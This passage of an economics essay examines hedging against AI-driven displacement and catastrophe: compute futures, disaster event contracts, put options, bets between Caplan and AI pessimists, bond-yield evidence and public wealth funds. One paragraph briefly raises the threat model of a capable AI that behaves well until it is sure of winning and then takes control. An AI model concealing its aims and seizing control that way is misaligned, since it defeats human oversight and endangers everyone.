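There is no agreed unit of computing either. CME and Silicon Data's plan in May converted time on other chips into H100 hours at fixed rates (*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, 2026). Kalshi prefers a separate contract for each chip (Bulusu, 2026, *Kalshi backs tailored compute derivatives over universal units*). Separate contracts leave each buyer with less basis risk but spread a small number of traders across more markets.

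### Why computing time is not like gold

The price of a future on something storable has to stay close to what the thing costs today. If gold costs $4,000 an ounce, and interest and storage cost 5% a year, a one-year future should cost about $4,200. At $4,500, a trader could borrow money, buy gold, sell the future and deliver the gold a year later for a guaranteed profit of $300. Traders who do this push the two prices back together.

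An hour of chip time that nobody uses today is gone. Nobody can buy hours in January and deliver them in December, so the usual formula no longer holds:

Storable good: F = S × (1 + r + c)

Computing time: F = E(S_T) + risk premium

F is the futures price, S is today's price and c is the yearly storage cost as a fraction of S. E(S_T) is the price traders expect at the end of the contract. If a chip rents for $2 an hour today, a one-year future on that rent could trade at $1.20 or $3, and neither price would give anyone a guaranteed profit.

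People can store the chip itself, and its owner can sell all of its future hours. The price of a new chip should therefore roughly equal the sum of the futures prices for its hours over its whole life, minus running costs. But this limits only the total and leaves the price for any single month largely open. Chips also age quickly, since new generations arrive every 18 to 24 months, according to *AI Token Futures Market* (2026).

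The CFTC mentions electricity, which has the same problem, as a precedent. In Bessembinder and Lemmon's (2002) model of electricity markets, futures can cost more than the expected price when sudden price spikes are likely, because companies that must buy power will pay to avoid them. AI developers might pay a similar premium. A seller who owns no chips cannot hedge by buying computing time in advance and storing it, so it would want a high price for bearing the risk.

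### A hedge for costs, not for catastrophe

Rents for AI chips could move either way in an AI catastrophe. Rapid automation would increase demand for chips, but better chips and more efficient models could make a given chip cheaper to rent. H100 rents fell from as much as $8 an hour in 2023 to about $2 in late 2024, while the use of AI was growing fast. After a serious accident, a government might order AI systems to shut down, which would leave chips idle and lower rents. An attack that destroyed data centres would raise rents. A worker or hospital trying to hedge therefore wouldn't know whether to buy or sell.

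Even for a developer, these contracts cover only part of the bill. *TokenBank* (2026) describes similar contracts on the price of using AI models. The customer receives N × (P − K), where N is the amount it expects to spend at today's price, and P and K are the later price and the agreed price, each as a multiple of today's. A law firm that expects to spend $100,000 and agrees on K = 1 receives $30,000 if prices rise by 30%. If it uses twice as much AI as planned, the price rise adds $60,000 to its bill, and the contract covers half of that increase.

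### Contracts on a stated disaster

An event contract could pay out on the disaster itself. For example, it might pay $1 if a single AI incident caused more than $10 billion in insured losses by the end of 2028, and nothing if the losses were $9.9 billion. Hospitals, utilities and insurers might buy it, and the investors who now hold catastrophe bonds might sell it. Someone would have to decide which losses AI caused, just as the index triggers in some catastrophe bonds require someone to decide which losses a disaster caused.

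A contract's terms could also defeat the hedge. Under the H100 contract terms on Robinhood, every "above" contract pays nothing if no index data is published by the expiry date. If disaster cover had a similar clause, a disaster that stopped the publisher from reporting the loss could leave the buyer with no payout.

Kalshi requires traders to deposit the most they could lose, according to UA.News' *На платформі прогнозних ринків Kalshi обсяги інституційних торгів зросли на 4 124%*, a Ukrainian account of Fortune's reporting. This removes most of the counterparty risk but makes cover for rare events expensive. Someone who sells a one-year contract that pays $1 if an event with a 1% chance occurs must deposit nearly $1. If that money could earn 4% elsewhere and the exchange paid no interest on it, the seller would need to charge about 5 cents to break even, which is five times the expected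 payout.

Little of the trading on Kalshi is hedging. Sports and combination bets made up about 85% of its volume in the 30 days to 20 November, while financial and economic contracts together made up less than 1%. But the report that gives these figures also describes a recycling company that used contracts on an official price index to hedge the price of cardboard. An employer or a union could use a contract on employment in a similar way if enough people were willing to trade it.

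### What American law allows

An exchange can list an event contract without waiting for approval if it certifies that the contract complies with the law. The CFTC can suspend the contract while it investigates whether the certification was false. It did this twice in late October 2026, according to National Law Review's *Not So Fast*. One order concerned a single certification that covered too many kinds of basketball bet. The other concerned whether rare final scores in football had any economic consequence. An event contract can count as a swap under the CFTC's authority only if the event has such a consequence, as an AI disaster easily would.

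A greater obstacle is that the Commodity Exchange Act lets the CFTC ban an event contract as contrary to the public interest if it involves crime, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or something similar. An AI-run attack on a power grid would be a crime and perhaps terrorism, so the CFTC could block a contract on it. A contract on deaths from a faulty medical model might be legal, since those deaths need not involve a crime. A contract covering every kind of AI loss would include both sorts of event, so an exchange could not be sure in advance whether the CFTC would allow it.

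### Should anyone be paid when a disaster happens?

In July 2003 two American senators drew attention to a Pentagon plan for a market where people could bet on political events in the Middle East, with an assassination given as an example on its website. The Pentagon cancelled the plan a day later. People objected partly because profiting from deaths disgusted them. Life insurance once faced similar criticism, but few people now mind it, because the person who receives the money has usually suffered a loss.

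The more practical objection is that someone might cause the disaster to collect the payout. Insurance law limits this danger by requiring buyers to have an insurable interest, meaning they would lose something if the event happened, so people cannot normally insure a stranger's house. Event contracts have no such rule. An attacker could buy the AI disaster contract before an attack, and an employee who knew of a dangerous fault could buy it instead of reporting the fault.

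A market that can pay out only half a million dollars creates little temptation to carry out an attack, but one large enough to cover billions in losses would offer a much larger reward. Attackers can already profit by shorting the shares of the company they plan to attack, so the motive would not be wholly new, but the contract would pay more reliably than a bet on how share prices react.

An exchange could reduce the danger by selling the contract only to businesses that prove the disaster would hurt them, and by capping the payout at their likely loss. Speculators could still sell cover. But a business that no longer needed its contract could sell it only to another business with the same exposure, and the market would have even fewer traders than the markets that have already failed.

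## Can someone who expects a catastrophe trade on that belief?

People who think AI will cause a disaster could bet against the stock market today, without waiting for new contracts. The economist Tyler Cowen has spent two years asking why so few of them do. He first asked in *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. Effective altruists are part of a movement to do as much good as possible with their time and money, and many of them worry about AI. Cowen wrote that he had never met one who understood finance as well as the other subjects they had mastered.

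By August 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen had suggested keeping most savings in shares and spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay out only if the market collapses. Anyone who turned out to be wrong could think of the money as a mistaken insurance policy. He suspects that people who refuse to buy the options don't really expect AI to turn out so badly. He argues that owning Nvidia shares doesn't test their beliefs, because those shares can earn a normal return even if the owner is wrong about AI.

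### Would the market fall before the end?

Cowen was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a small chance that it kills everyone. A bet against shares would lose money in a boom, and nobody could collect on it if everyone died. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice. They told him to buy Nvidia, and some recommend options that pay if the whole market soars. Their belief that AI will become extremely powerful matters more for share prices than their belief that it might then kill people.

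Cowen's trade therefore pays only if markets crash while exchanges still work. He thinks most bad scenarios pass through such a stage. A critic replied that AI systems would already control all infrastructure by the time anyone started to worry. Cowen points out in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) that the critic is already worried, and asks why nobody else would start worrying as cyberattacks and other incidents multiplied.

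This is a good reply to someone who expects years of worsening incidents. It works less well against someone who thinks a capable AI would behave until it was sure of winning. That view rests on an argument about incentives. Other investors can already read the argument and reject it, and there may be no further evidence to change their minds. Share prices could also keep rising as the danger grew, since the AI companies might be very profitable.

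### Selling shares short

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and has to buy them back later to return them. The trade makes money if the price falls. But while the seller waits, shares tend to rise, and the seller has to pay the lender any dividends on the borrowed shares.

Suppose someone sells $100,000 of borrowed index shares and deposits $50,000 with the broker, who then holds $150,000. Under the usual American minimum, the account must hold at least 130% of the cost of buying back the shares. If the market rises by 15.4%, buying them back costs $115,400, and the $150,000 is about 130% of that. If the market rises any further, the broker demands more money, which is known as a margin call. If the seller cannot pay, the broker closes the position and the seller loses about $15,400.

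The market might rise by 50% and then halve, ending 25% below its starting level. The seller would be right about the crash, but would make $25,000 only if they could find another $45,000 at the market's peak. Most people who expect an AI boom followed by a disaster should therefore avoid short sales, even if they are confident about the disaster.

### Buying put options

A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price until a set date. The buyer can lose no more than the price of the option, so there are no margin calls. Suppose an index stands at 100 and a one-year put with a fixed price of 60 costs $0.50. An investor who fears a catastrophe spends $5,000 on 10,000 of them. If the index ends the year at 50, each option pays $10, for a total of $100,000. If it ends at 61, the options pay nothing.

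The owner can also sell the options during a market panic. If the index fell to 70 after six months and traders expected yearly volatility of 50%, each option would be worth about $4.50 under the standard pricing formula, nine times what it cost. Cowen's plan relies on being able to sell this way, which partly addresses the worry about collecting in time.

A buyer does not need to know when the disaster will come, but waiting is expensive. Someone who spent $5,000 a year for twenty years without a crash would give up about $165,000 if the money could have earned 5% a year. Cowen is right that they would not need ten-year options. Buying a new one-year option each year lets the fixed price rise with the market, whereas a ten-year option bought today with a fixed price of 60 would be worthless if the index first tripled and then halved. However, yearly options may not cover a fall spread over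 several years. If the index fell by 30% in each of two years, it would end up 51% lower, but an option that required a fall of more than 40% within the year would expire worthless both times.

At these prices, the buyer breaks even on average if the chance of the crash is 5% a year. Someone who sees a 20% chance of extinction within ten years, and thinks a crash would come first in half of those cases, would put the chance of a crash that pays off in time at only about 1% a year. The options would then cost five times their expected payout, and a sincere pessimist could reasonably refuse them. Someone who also expected large cyberattacks that humanity would survive might put the chance at 2%, so the options would cost 2.5 times their expected payout. That is below the multiple of 3.2 in the earlier household example, so a household that faced the same loss in a crash should buy a few.

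Cowen adds that if the world ends suddenly, people who bought puts out of their savings die without having consumed less. This holds for savings they would otherwise have left untouched, but a person who expects an early death would do better to spend their savings.

### More targeted trades

A trader could look for the companies that AI would hurt or help instead of betting on the whole market. The Economist's reply to Cowen, which Hindustan Times republished in September 2026, notes that fear of AI-enabled hacking has helped lift the shares of cyber-security firms. CrowdStrike's share price had more than doubled in six months, to almost 200 times forecast yearly earnings. A new buyer pays a lot for that protection and could lose heavily if the fear fades.

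The article also suggests credit default swaps on regional banks, which may be easier to hack than large ones. The buyer of a swap pays a yearly premium, and the seller compensates them if a borrower fails to repay its debt. Suppose cover on $10 million of a bank's debt costs 1% a year, or $100,000. If the bank defaults and its creditors recover 40% of their money, the buyer receives $6 million. If instead other investors become more worried and the premium rises to 4% with four years left, the buyer could sell the contract for about $1 million.

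Funds can make this trade, but households rarely can, because dealers usually trade in millions of dollars. The trade also carries basis risk. If a government rescued a hacked bank before it defaulted, the swap would pay nothing, even if customers had lost access to their accounts for weeks. The sellers of the swaps might also fail in a disaster large enough to bankrupt many banks at once.

### Borrowing against the end of the world

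A person who expects extinction could avoid the problem of collecting a payout afterwards by taking the money first. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), the economist Bryan Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and argues that pessimists would do so if they took their own view seriously.

However, borrowing is worthwhile only if the chance of extinction is high enough to justify the interest. Suppose someone can borrow $10,000 for five years at 10% a year, and would be equally happy to have $10,000 now or $12,167 in five years, which is what it would grow to at 4% a year. They will owe $16,105 if the world survives. The loan is worthwhile if the chance of survival is below 12,167/16,105, or about 76%. They would therefore have to put the chance of extinction within five years at about 24% or more, and someone who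 puts it at 10% should not take the loan. A cautious person would need a higher chance than 24%, because they might survive with large debts.

Prepaid bets work in the same way. In January 2017, Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI will kill everyone (Caplan, 2017). If AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. He also wins if a person deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world. Caplan's heirs inherit the right to the money, and Yudkowsky's heir takes on the debt only if they inherit more than $200 from him.

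Doubling $100 in 13 years is a real (after-inflation) return of 5.5% a year. Caplan therefore described the arrangement as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner commented that, apart from the publicity, it was just a loan. If Caplan could otherwise have earned 1% a year, his $100 would have grown to $114, so the bet was a good deal for him as long as the chance of losing was below 43%. We can infer little more from his willingness to bet than that he thought the chance was below that level.

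Yudkowsky's side of the bet is even less informative. He explained in a comment that he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, so he wanted Caplan to be betting on human survival. He added that the bet did not necessarily express a strong belief.

In 2026 Greg Colbourn accepted a similar bet. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn will owe $500 plus inflation if the world survives until 2030. Caplan would get the same doubling as in the earlier bet, but in under four years. Assuming the same 1% alternative return, this bet suits Caplan if the yearly chance of the world ending is below about 15%, compared with about 4% for the earlier bet. Colbourn had agreed to a larger bet in 2024, in which the other side gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Colbourn or his heirs will owe twice that sum plus inflation if any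 of them is alive at the end of 2027.

Such bets are hard to make large because the optimist has to trust the pessimist to repay. The more firmly pessimists expect a catastrophe, the more likely they are to have spent everything by the time the debt is due. The optimist could demand $200 in cash as security for each $100 lent, but the pessimist would then have less to spend than before the bet. A house works better as security because its owner can keep living in it. But a loan secured by a house is a mortgage, which banks already offer at lower rates.

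### Hedging a cause instead of a household

Unlike a household, a donor can use the money from a hedge to fund research on making AI safe. If AI progresses faster than expected, that research may become more urgent, and each dollar given to it might do more good. In mission hedging, a donor buys assets that rise in value when the problem they care about gets worse. For AI, that could mean holding shares in the companies whose work the donor fears.

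Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for donors, tested this idea in a model in 2022 and came out mostly against it. The donor chooses between a hedge, such as AI shares, and a diversified portfolio that aims for the best return for its risk. In his main version, the good that a dollar does rises in proportion to AI progress. The hedge then has an extra value of

ρ × σ_b × σ_x

Here ρ is the correlation between the hedge and AI progress, σ_b is the volatility of AI progress, and σ_x is the volatility of the hedge. Dickens estimated σ_b from industry revenues, benchmark scores and forecasts of when AI would match people, and got about 14% a year. He thought a simple hedge would have a correlation of at most 0.3.

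A rough calculation with his inputs shows why the hedge does worse than a diversified portfolio. If the donor borrows at 2% to bring either one up to a volatility of 30%, the diversified portfolio returns about 12% a year and the hedge about 8%. The hedge's extra value is 0.3 × 0.14 × 0.30, or a little over one percentage point, which leaves it almost three points behind. It would need a correlation close to 1 to match the diversified portfolio.

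The correlations Dickens could measure were even lower. Across American industries from 1973 to 2013, the average correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns was 0.21. After he removed the movements of the whole market, it was 0.04. An index of semiconductor shares followed AI benchmark scores only slightly more closely than the S&P 500 did. He also tried a version in which the donor's wealth keeps growing until transformative AI arrives, and found no plausible inputs that favoured the hedge.

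He admits that he more or less made up the formulas for how much good a dollar does. His data also end before ChatGPT's release, when no large listed company earned most of its money from AI models. Someone who bought Nvidia as a mission hedge in 2022 would have done extremely well, though one good outcome does not prove that the correlation was high. Shares in companies more focused on AI now exist, so a new estimate might favour the hedge more. The model also leaves out whether buying the shares helps AI companies raise money, which would work against the donor's cause.

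### Why boom or doom should raise interest rates

If many investors acted on a belief in transformative AI, their trades should move prices, including those of assets unrelated to AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that the long-term real interest rate is the best indicator of this belief. Share prices can obscure fears of catastrophe because AI profits push them up. Real interest rates should rise whether investors expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill them.

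The reasoning starts with someone who lends a dollar for a year. They give up a dollar's worth of consumption now and get back 1 + r dollars next year. If their consumption grows by g, each of those dollars is worth less to them, by a factor of (1 + g)^(−γ), where γ is risk aversion as before. If there is a probability δ that everyone dies, the dollars are worth nothing in that case. The lender also discounts next year by a factor β out of impatience. They are willing to lend a little more until

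1 = β × (1 − δ) × (1 + r) × (1 + g)^(−γ)

When the numbers are small, this is close to

r = ρ + δ + γg

where ρ now stands for the yearly rate of impatience. Chow and colleagues include the risk of extinction in ρ, but the result is the same.

In their example, γ is 1 and impatience is 1% a year. With growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone knew growth would be 30%, they would want to borrow against their future income, and the rate would have to rise to 31% to persuade anyone to save. If growth stayed at 2% but there was a 5% chance of extinction each year, the rate would be about 8%.

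There is some evidence that people invest less in their future when they expect a shorter life. Chow and colleagues cite research on Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years. People who learn early that they carry the gene are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college, presumably because they will have less time to benefit from a degree.

At the end of 2022, however, the American government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of just 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI for decades or they were making an enormous mistake. Anyone who thought investors were mistaken could profit by selling long-term bonds short. If the real yield on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end rises by one percentage point, its price falls by about a quarter. *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI*,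 an earlier discussion of investing for a gradual arrival of powerful AI, also recommended betting against bonds, and buying AI shares and assets that gain from volatility.

### What bond yields did when new models appeared

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that yields usually moved in the opposite direction. Their July 2026 version examines US government bonds before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outside testers had early access.

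Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the result with 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year. Over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and after a correction for testing many kinds of bond, chance would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time. A second test, which shifts the yield data forwards and backwards in time, gives 8%. When they widened the window to 30 days on either side, the figures rose to 13% and 15%, too high to rule out chance by the usual standards.

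They then used Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, to judge what each release revealed. Forecasters moved the expected arrival of general AI earlier after 17 releases and later after 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 that suggested faster progress. In the narrower window, the random-date test gives a probability of 0.7% for that result.

Thirty releases with overlapping windows are not much data, and one of them came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Yields still fell around the faster-progress releases when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three dates, but some of those results were no longer statistically significant. An earlier version of their paper found the same fall using only releases from 2023 and 2024, so the later releases are a partial check on that result. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved consistently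 around the releases.

In the standard theory, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth or think that extinction (or unlimited abundance) has become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the lower yields, the average release would have had to reduce expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of yearly risk. Evidence of faster AI progress seems unlikely to reassure investors that much about extinction, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations.

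### How displacement could lower rates

The g in the interest rate formula is the growth of the lender's own consumption. Chow and colleagues assume that it moves with the economy's growth, but displacement breaks that link. Chen's household shows how much this matters. Its one-year real interest rate depends on what it thinks has a 1% chance of happening each year:

| Event with a 1% yearly chance | The household's consumption afterwards | Real interest rate |
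|---|---|---|
| None | No change | 12.8% |
| An AI boom that everyone shares | 50% higher | 13.7% |
| Extinction | None | 13.9% |
| An AI boom that displaces the household | 25% lower | 10.4% |

As before, the model's rates are far too high, so only the differences between them matter. Total consumption rises by half in both booms. When the household shares in the boom, it has less reason to save, so the rate rises. If the boom instead makes the household poorer, it wants to save for the bad year and accepts a lower rate. Chen's household pays extra for AI shares for the same reason.

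Caleb Maresca of New York University reached a similar conclusion with a larger model, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the risk-free rate falls almost to zero. The result depends on how the model divides the gains. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca had found that rates would rise if households competed for wealth before AI arrived.

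Chow and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave two replies. The first was that the rich have the most influence on prices, so even if only a small elite gained, its members would push interest rates up by trying to spend their future wealth early. The second was that they doubted the economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. The first reply works if future winners know who they are and can borrow against their gains. A founder who has not yet started a company can do neither, which leaves bond trading to people who fear losing out.

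Some evidence fits the displacement explanation. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell after companies released models they kept under their own control but rose after the release of models that anyone could download. Investors may expect the gains from downloadable models to spread more widely. They could also have reacted to other differences between the companies.

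Rates could also have fallen for reasons other than displacement. If AI profits go mostly to rich people who save much of their income, their savings could push rates down even while everyone becomes better off. Kung, Lustig and Paron propose in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. But Andrews and Farboodi found that the cost of insuring against an American government default showed no clear change around the releases, which counts against that idea. PIMCO, a large bond investor, estimates that about half of the fall came from a smaller term premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding long-term bonds. That would fit with bonds having become more useful as a hedge, but it doesn't show what investors want to hedge against.

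### What low rates can and cannot show

Low interest rates are fairly good evidence that investors as a group do not expect everyone to become much richer soon. They are much weaker evidence about disaster, because some disasters push rates up and others push them down. People save more, which lowers rates, if they fear displacement or an attack or accident that would leave them alive but poorer. Only extinction gives them a reason to stop saving, which would raise rates.

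Opposite fears can cancel out in interest rates, as they can in AI share prices. In Chen's model, a 1% yearly chance of displacement lowers the interest rate, and a 2.2% yearly chance of extinction raises it back to 12.8%, the same rate as in the first row of the table, where investors expect nothing unusual. Someone who saw only the interest rate could not distinguish the two cases, even though a 2.2% yearly risk amounts to roughly a one in five chance of extinction within ten years.

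If most investors believed in a 10% yearly chance of extinction, interest rates should be about ten percentage points higher, and only a very strong fear of displacement could offset that increase. Low rates therefore make it unlikely that such a belief is common among the people who set bond prices.

Market prices that don't reflect an expected catastrophe do not show that the belief is wrong. Markets usually correct mistakes because someone profits from doing so, but an investor who correctly foresees extinction can profit only if other people come to agree while there is still time to spend the money. That investor might save less and enjoy life more, but it would probably take millions of people doing the same to move interest rates.

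## Can public transfers or public ownership replace the missing hedge?

People who cannot insure themselves against displacement might try to stop AI instead. Chen models this possibility in an extension of his paper, in which a household stands to gain from AI in most cases but blocks it anyway because it cannot protect itself against the bad case. Chen then asks whether the government could compensate the household after a singularity.

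### A household that would rather stop AI

In this version, a singularity raises total consumption by half but can be good or bad for the household. In the good outcome, which has a 70% chance, the household's share of consumption rises from 70% to 100%, so it consumes 2.14 times as much as before. In the bad outcome, its share halves and its consumption falls by 25%, as in the baseline. The household can block AI in advance by permanently giving up 1% of its consumption, which represents the waste that a government ban would cause.

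Chen assumes this household has a risk aversion of 10, which makes the gamble as bad for it as a certain 14% loss of consumption. The yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, and the household would give up as much as 1.15% of its consumption forever to avoid it. A ban would lower its consumption by 1%, so the household chooses the ban. If it could buy the owners' private stakes, it would consume 50% more after either kind of singularity and would let AI go ahead.

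The result depends on that unusually high risk aversion. With a risk aversion of 9, the household would pay only 0.96%, so it would not choose the ban. With a value of 4, which the rest of the paper uses, the household values the gamble as much as a certain gain of about 8% and would refuse even a free ban.

The treatment of extinction is a more serious problem. Chen's example gives each singularity a 5% chance of killing everyone and sets the utility of extinction at zero. But under the standard formula, the utility of consumption is always negative and approaches zero only as consumption grows without limit, so extinction counts as better than any possible life. Without the 5% risk, the household would pay more for a ban, up to 1.23%, so the chance that AI kills everyone makes the household less willing to stop it.

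Chen calls this choice conservative because it weakens the case for a ban, yet the household still wants one. This is a reasonable defence of one half of the proposition, but not of the other half, which says that a household with access to complete markets would never block AI that raises total output, as long as a ban has some small cost. If extinction were as bad for the household as losing half its consumption forever, it would pay about 7% of its consumption for a ban even with complete markets, because no asset pays out after extinction. Chen concedes in the preface that the proposition is incorrect as written and holds only without extinction risk.

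He suggests that calls to slow AI may partly reflect this inability to hedge. That is possible, but he offers no evidence, and people who fear extinction would have reason to want a slowdown even if they could hedge everything else.

### Efficient for whom?

Chen describes AI development as "socially efficient" in the Kaldor-Hicks sense, which means that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off. In the bad outcome, the household loses 17.5 of its 70 units of consumption. The owners could replace all of it and still have 80 units, compared with 30 before. The development counts as efficient even if they pay nothing and the household remains a quarter poorer.

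The household is therefore not making a mistake when it blocks an efficient technology. The efficiency test counts a dollar as equally valuable to a poor household and a rich owner. Chen also applies the test only to singularities that people survive, so it leaves out the chance of extinction. A binding promise of compensation would remove the household's fear of displacement. In a second extension, Chen examines how much compensation a government could deliver.

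### How much a transfer could restore

Suppose the government taxes the AI owners' consumption at a rate τ after a singularity and gives the money to the household. Chen assumes that a fraction δτ of the money is lost to waste, fraud and administration, so the fraction lost grows with the tax rate.

Let total consumption before the singularity be 1, of which the household has α. Afterwards the total is 1 + η. The household has a share φα of this and the owners have 1 − φα. The household's consumption after the transfer, as a multiple of what it had before, is

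(1 + η) × [φα + τ(1 − δτ)(1 − φα)] / α

The first term in the square brackets is what the household keeps without help, and the second is the tax revenue that reaches it. In Chen's large case, output rises tenfold but the household keeps only 5% of its former share. The table compares this with the baseline, using a tax of 30% and a δ of 0.9, so that 27% of the revenue is lost:

| | Baseline | Large singularity |
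|---|---|---|
| Total consumption, starting from 100 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Household without a transfer, starting from 70 | 52.5 | 35 |
| Owners before tax | 97.5 | 965 |
| Tax revenue | 29.3 | 289.5 |
| Revenue lost to waste | 7.9 | 78.2 |
| Household after the transfer | 73.9 | 246.3 |
| Household compared with before | 1.06 times | 3.5 times |

In the large case, the transfer turns a 50% loss into a 250% gain. The owners still end up with about 22 times what they started with.

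Chen concludes that transfers become compelling when growth is explosive enough to outweigh the waste. His formula supports a stronger claim, because the same wasteful tax also leaves the baseline household slightly better off than before. A tax of about 23% would fully restore that household's consumption, compared with about 4% in the large case.

He also calls the transfer "grossly inefficient", but 27% is a fairly modest loss. Even if 90% of the revenue disappeared, the household in the large case would end up 9% poorer than before the singularity, which is far better than losing half.

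### Could the government collect the money?

The formula assumes that the owners consume everything they receive. If they consumed a tenth of it and reinvested the rest, the 30% tax would raise a tenth as much, and the household in the large case would be left 20% poorer than before. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes once AI has replaced most labour, because wage tax revenue would shrink towards zero as a share of output. But they warn that if AI systems later absorb most resources for purposes other than human consumption, a consumption tax would also fail to reach those resources, and the government would have to tax AI capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best rate equals people's discount rate, or about 4% of the capital a year.

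The tax also has to reach the owners. If nine-tenths of the owners' consumption took place abroad, the household would again end up 20% poorer. The United States is in a good position because so many leading AI companies are American, but a country whose translators lose their work to an American model may have almost no owners to tax. It could apply its existing sales tax to AI services its residents buy, but much of that tax might fall on its own consumers, and it would not give them a share of the owners' gains.

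Chen's model leaves out politics, so the government always pays compensation. But as the legal scholar Hemel points out, today's lawmakers cannot commit future lawmakers to a tax policy. If the household in the blocking example sees an even chance of being fully compensated, it would still give up as much as about 0.4% of its consumption for a ban. It would therefore reject Chen's ban, which costs 1%, but accept one that costs less than about 0.4%.

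A promise of public transfers may be least reliable when people most need it. Workers today can strike, and governments depend on taxing their pay. After the large singularity, the owners would have 96.5% of consumption and workers would have lost most of this bargaining power. Epoch AI argues, in an essay on who controls capital once machines can do all the work, that transfers could continue indefinitely. Rich citizens pay taxes today partly because the others would punish anyone who cheated, and that could remain true. But Epoch AI also explains why people might want a stronger guarantee than one that the wealthy uphold among themselves.

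### A tax as a share in future firms

A profit tax gives the government a claim on the future profits of every company it can tax, including companies that nobody has founded yet. Savers cannot buy a claim on those unfounded companies, because their future founders cannot sell one yet.

Recall the fund that owns every existing firm. Innovation raises total profits from 100 to 150, but new firms earn 90 of this and the fund's income falls to 60. Now suppose the government taxes all profits and gives the revenue to the fund's owners. With a tax rate of t, they receive

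(1 − t) × 60 + t × 150 = 60 + 90t

America's federal corporate tax rate is 21%. If the government passed on all of that revenue, the owners would receive 79 instead of 60. A rate of 44% would bring them back to 100. Before the innovation, the tax would cost them nothing overall, since they would get back whatever they paid.

This assumes that the tax does not discourage people from founding firms. That depends on how the tax treats costs and losses. Suppose a founder invests $100 in a project, and the government taxes profits at 30% but lets her deduct the whole cost immediately. She saves $30 in tax, so in effect she has put in $70 and the government has put in $30. If the project brings in $400, the government takes $120 and she keeps $280. She has quadrupled her money, just as she would have without the tax. The government has in effect bought 30% of the project at cost.

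If the project fails, the government has to bear its $30 of the loss. A large company can deduct the loss from its other profits, but a start-up has none, so the government would have to pay it the $30. Korinek and Lockwood warn that treating gains and losses equally in this way is difficult in practice. Without equal treatment, the government takes 30% of the gains from successful projects and leaves founders with most of the losses from failed ones. Such payments would also attract false claims from people who never intended to build anything.

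*Trading with the Unborn* (2004) makes a related argument about risk between generations. It describes the trades people alive today would make with later generations if someone could negotiate for the unborn. It then shows that a government can reproduce those trades by taxing the amount by which shares beat safe investments. But such a tax helps a displaced worker only if the revenue reaches them, and America's corporate tax revenue goes into the general budget.

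### Four ways to arrange the payout

A government can wait and tax the gains, or people can acquire a claim on them in advance through a public wealth fund or individual accounts. AI companies could also promise to share their profits. The arrangements differ mainly in who could break the promise and whether they reach new firms:

| | When it is set up and pays | Cost if no AI boom comes | Who could undo it | Does it reach future firms? |
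|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised tax | Law in advance, money after the gains | Very little | Any later legislature | Yes, within the country's reach |
| Public wealth fund | Shares in advance, payments each year | The price of the shares, or their owners' loss if the state takes them | A legislature that redirects the payments | Only if new firms have to contribute |
| Individual capital accounts | Deposits in advance | The deposits, though savers keep what they are still worth | A legislature, but it would have to take private property | Mostly after they list on the stock market |
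| Windfall Clause | Promise in advance, money after enormous profits | Almost nothing | The company, unless somebody can enforce the promise | Only firms that sign |

How a fund gets its shares matters as much as who manages them. If it buys them at market prices, taxpayers pay the same high price for the hedge as any other investor. Taxpayers as a group then gain protection only if the sellers would otherwise have profited from displacement. If the government takes the shares without paying, the owners bear the cost of protecting citizens.

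### Half of every large AI company

The largest current proposal, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, payable in stock. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 18 June 2026. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in yearly sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Sanders' office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a yearly payout of 5% could give every American a little over $1,000.

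A household of two or three people would receive about $2,500 a year, a fifth of the $12,500 that the household in earlier sections stood to lose. If AI dividends became 3.2 times as large, as they do in Chen's baseline, and payments rose with them, the household would receive about $8,000, or nearly two-thirds of its loss. It would qualify even if it had no savings. However, the fund would spend much of its money on people whose jobs were safe and who had lost nothing.

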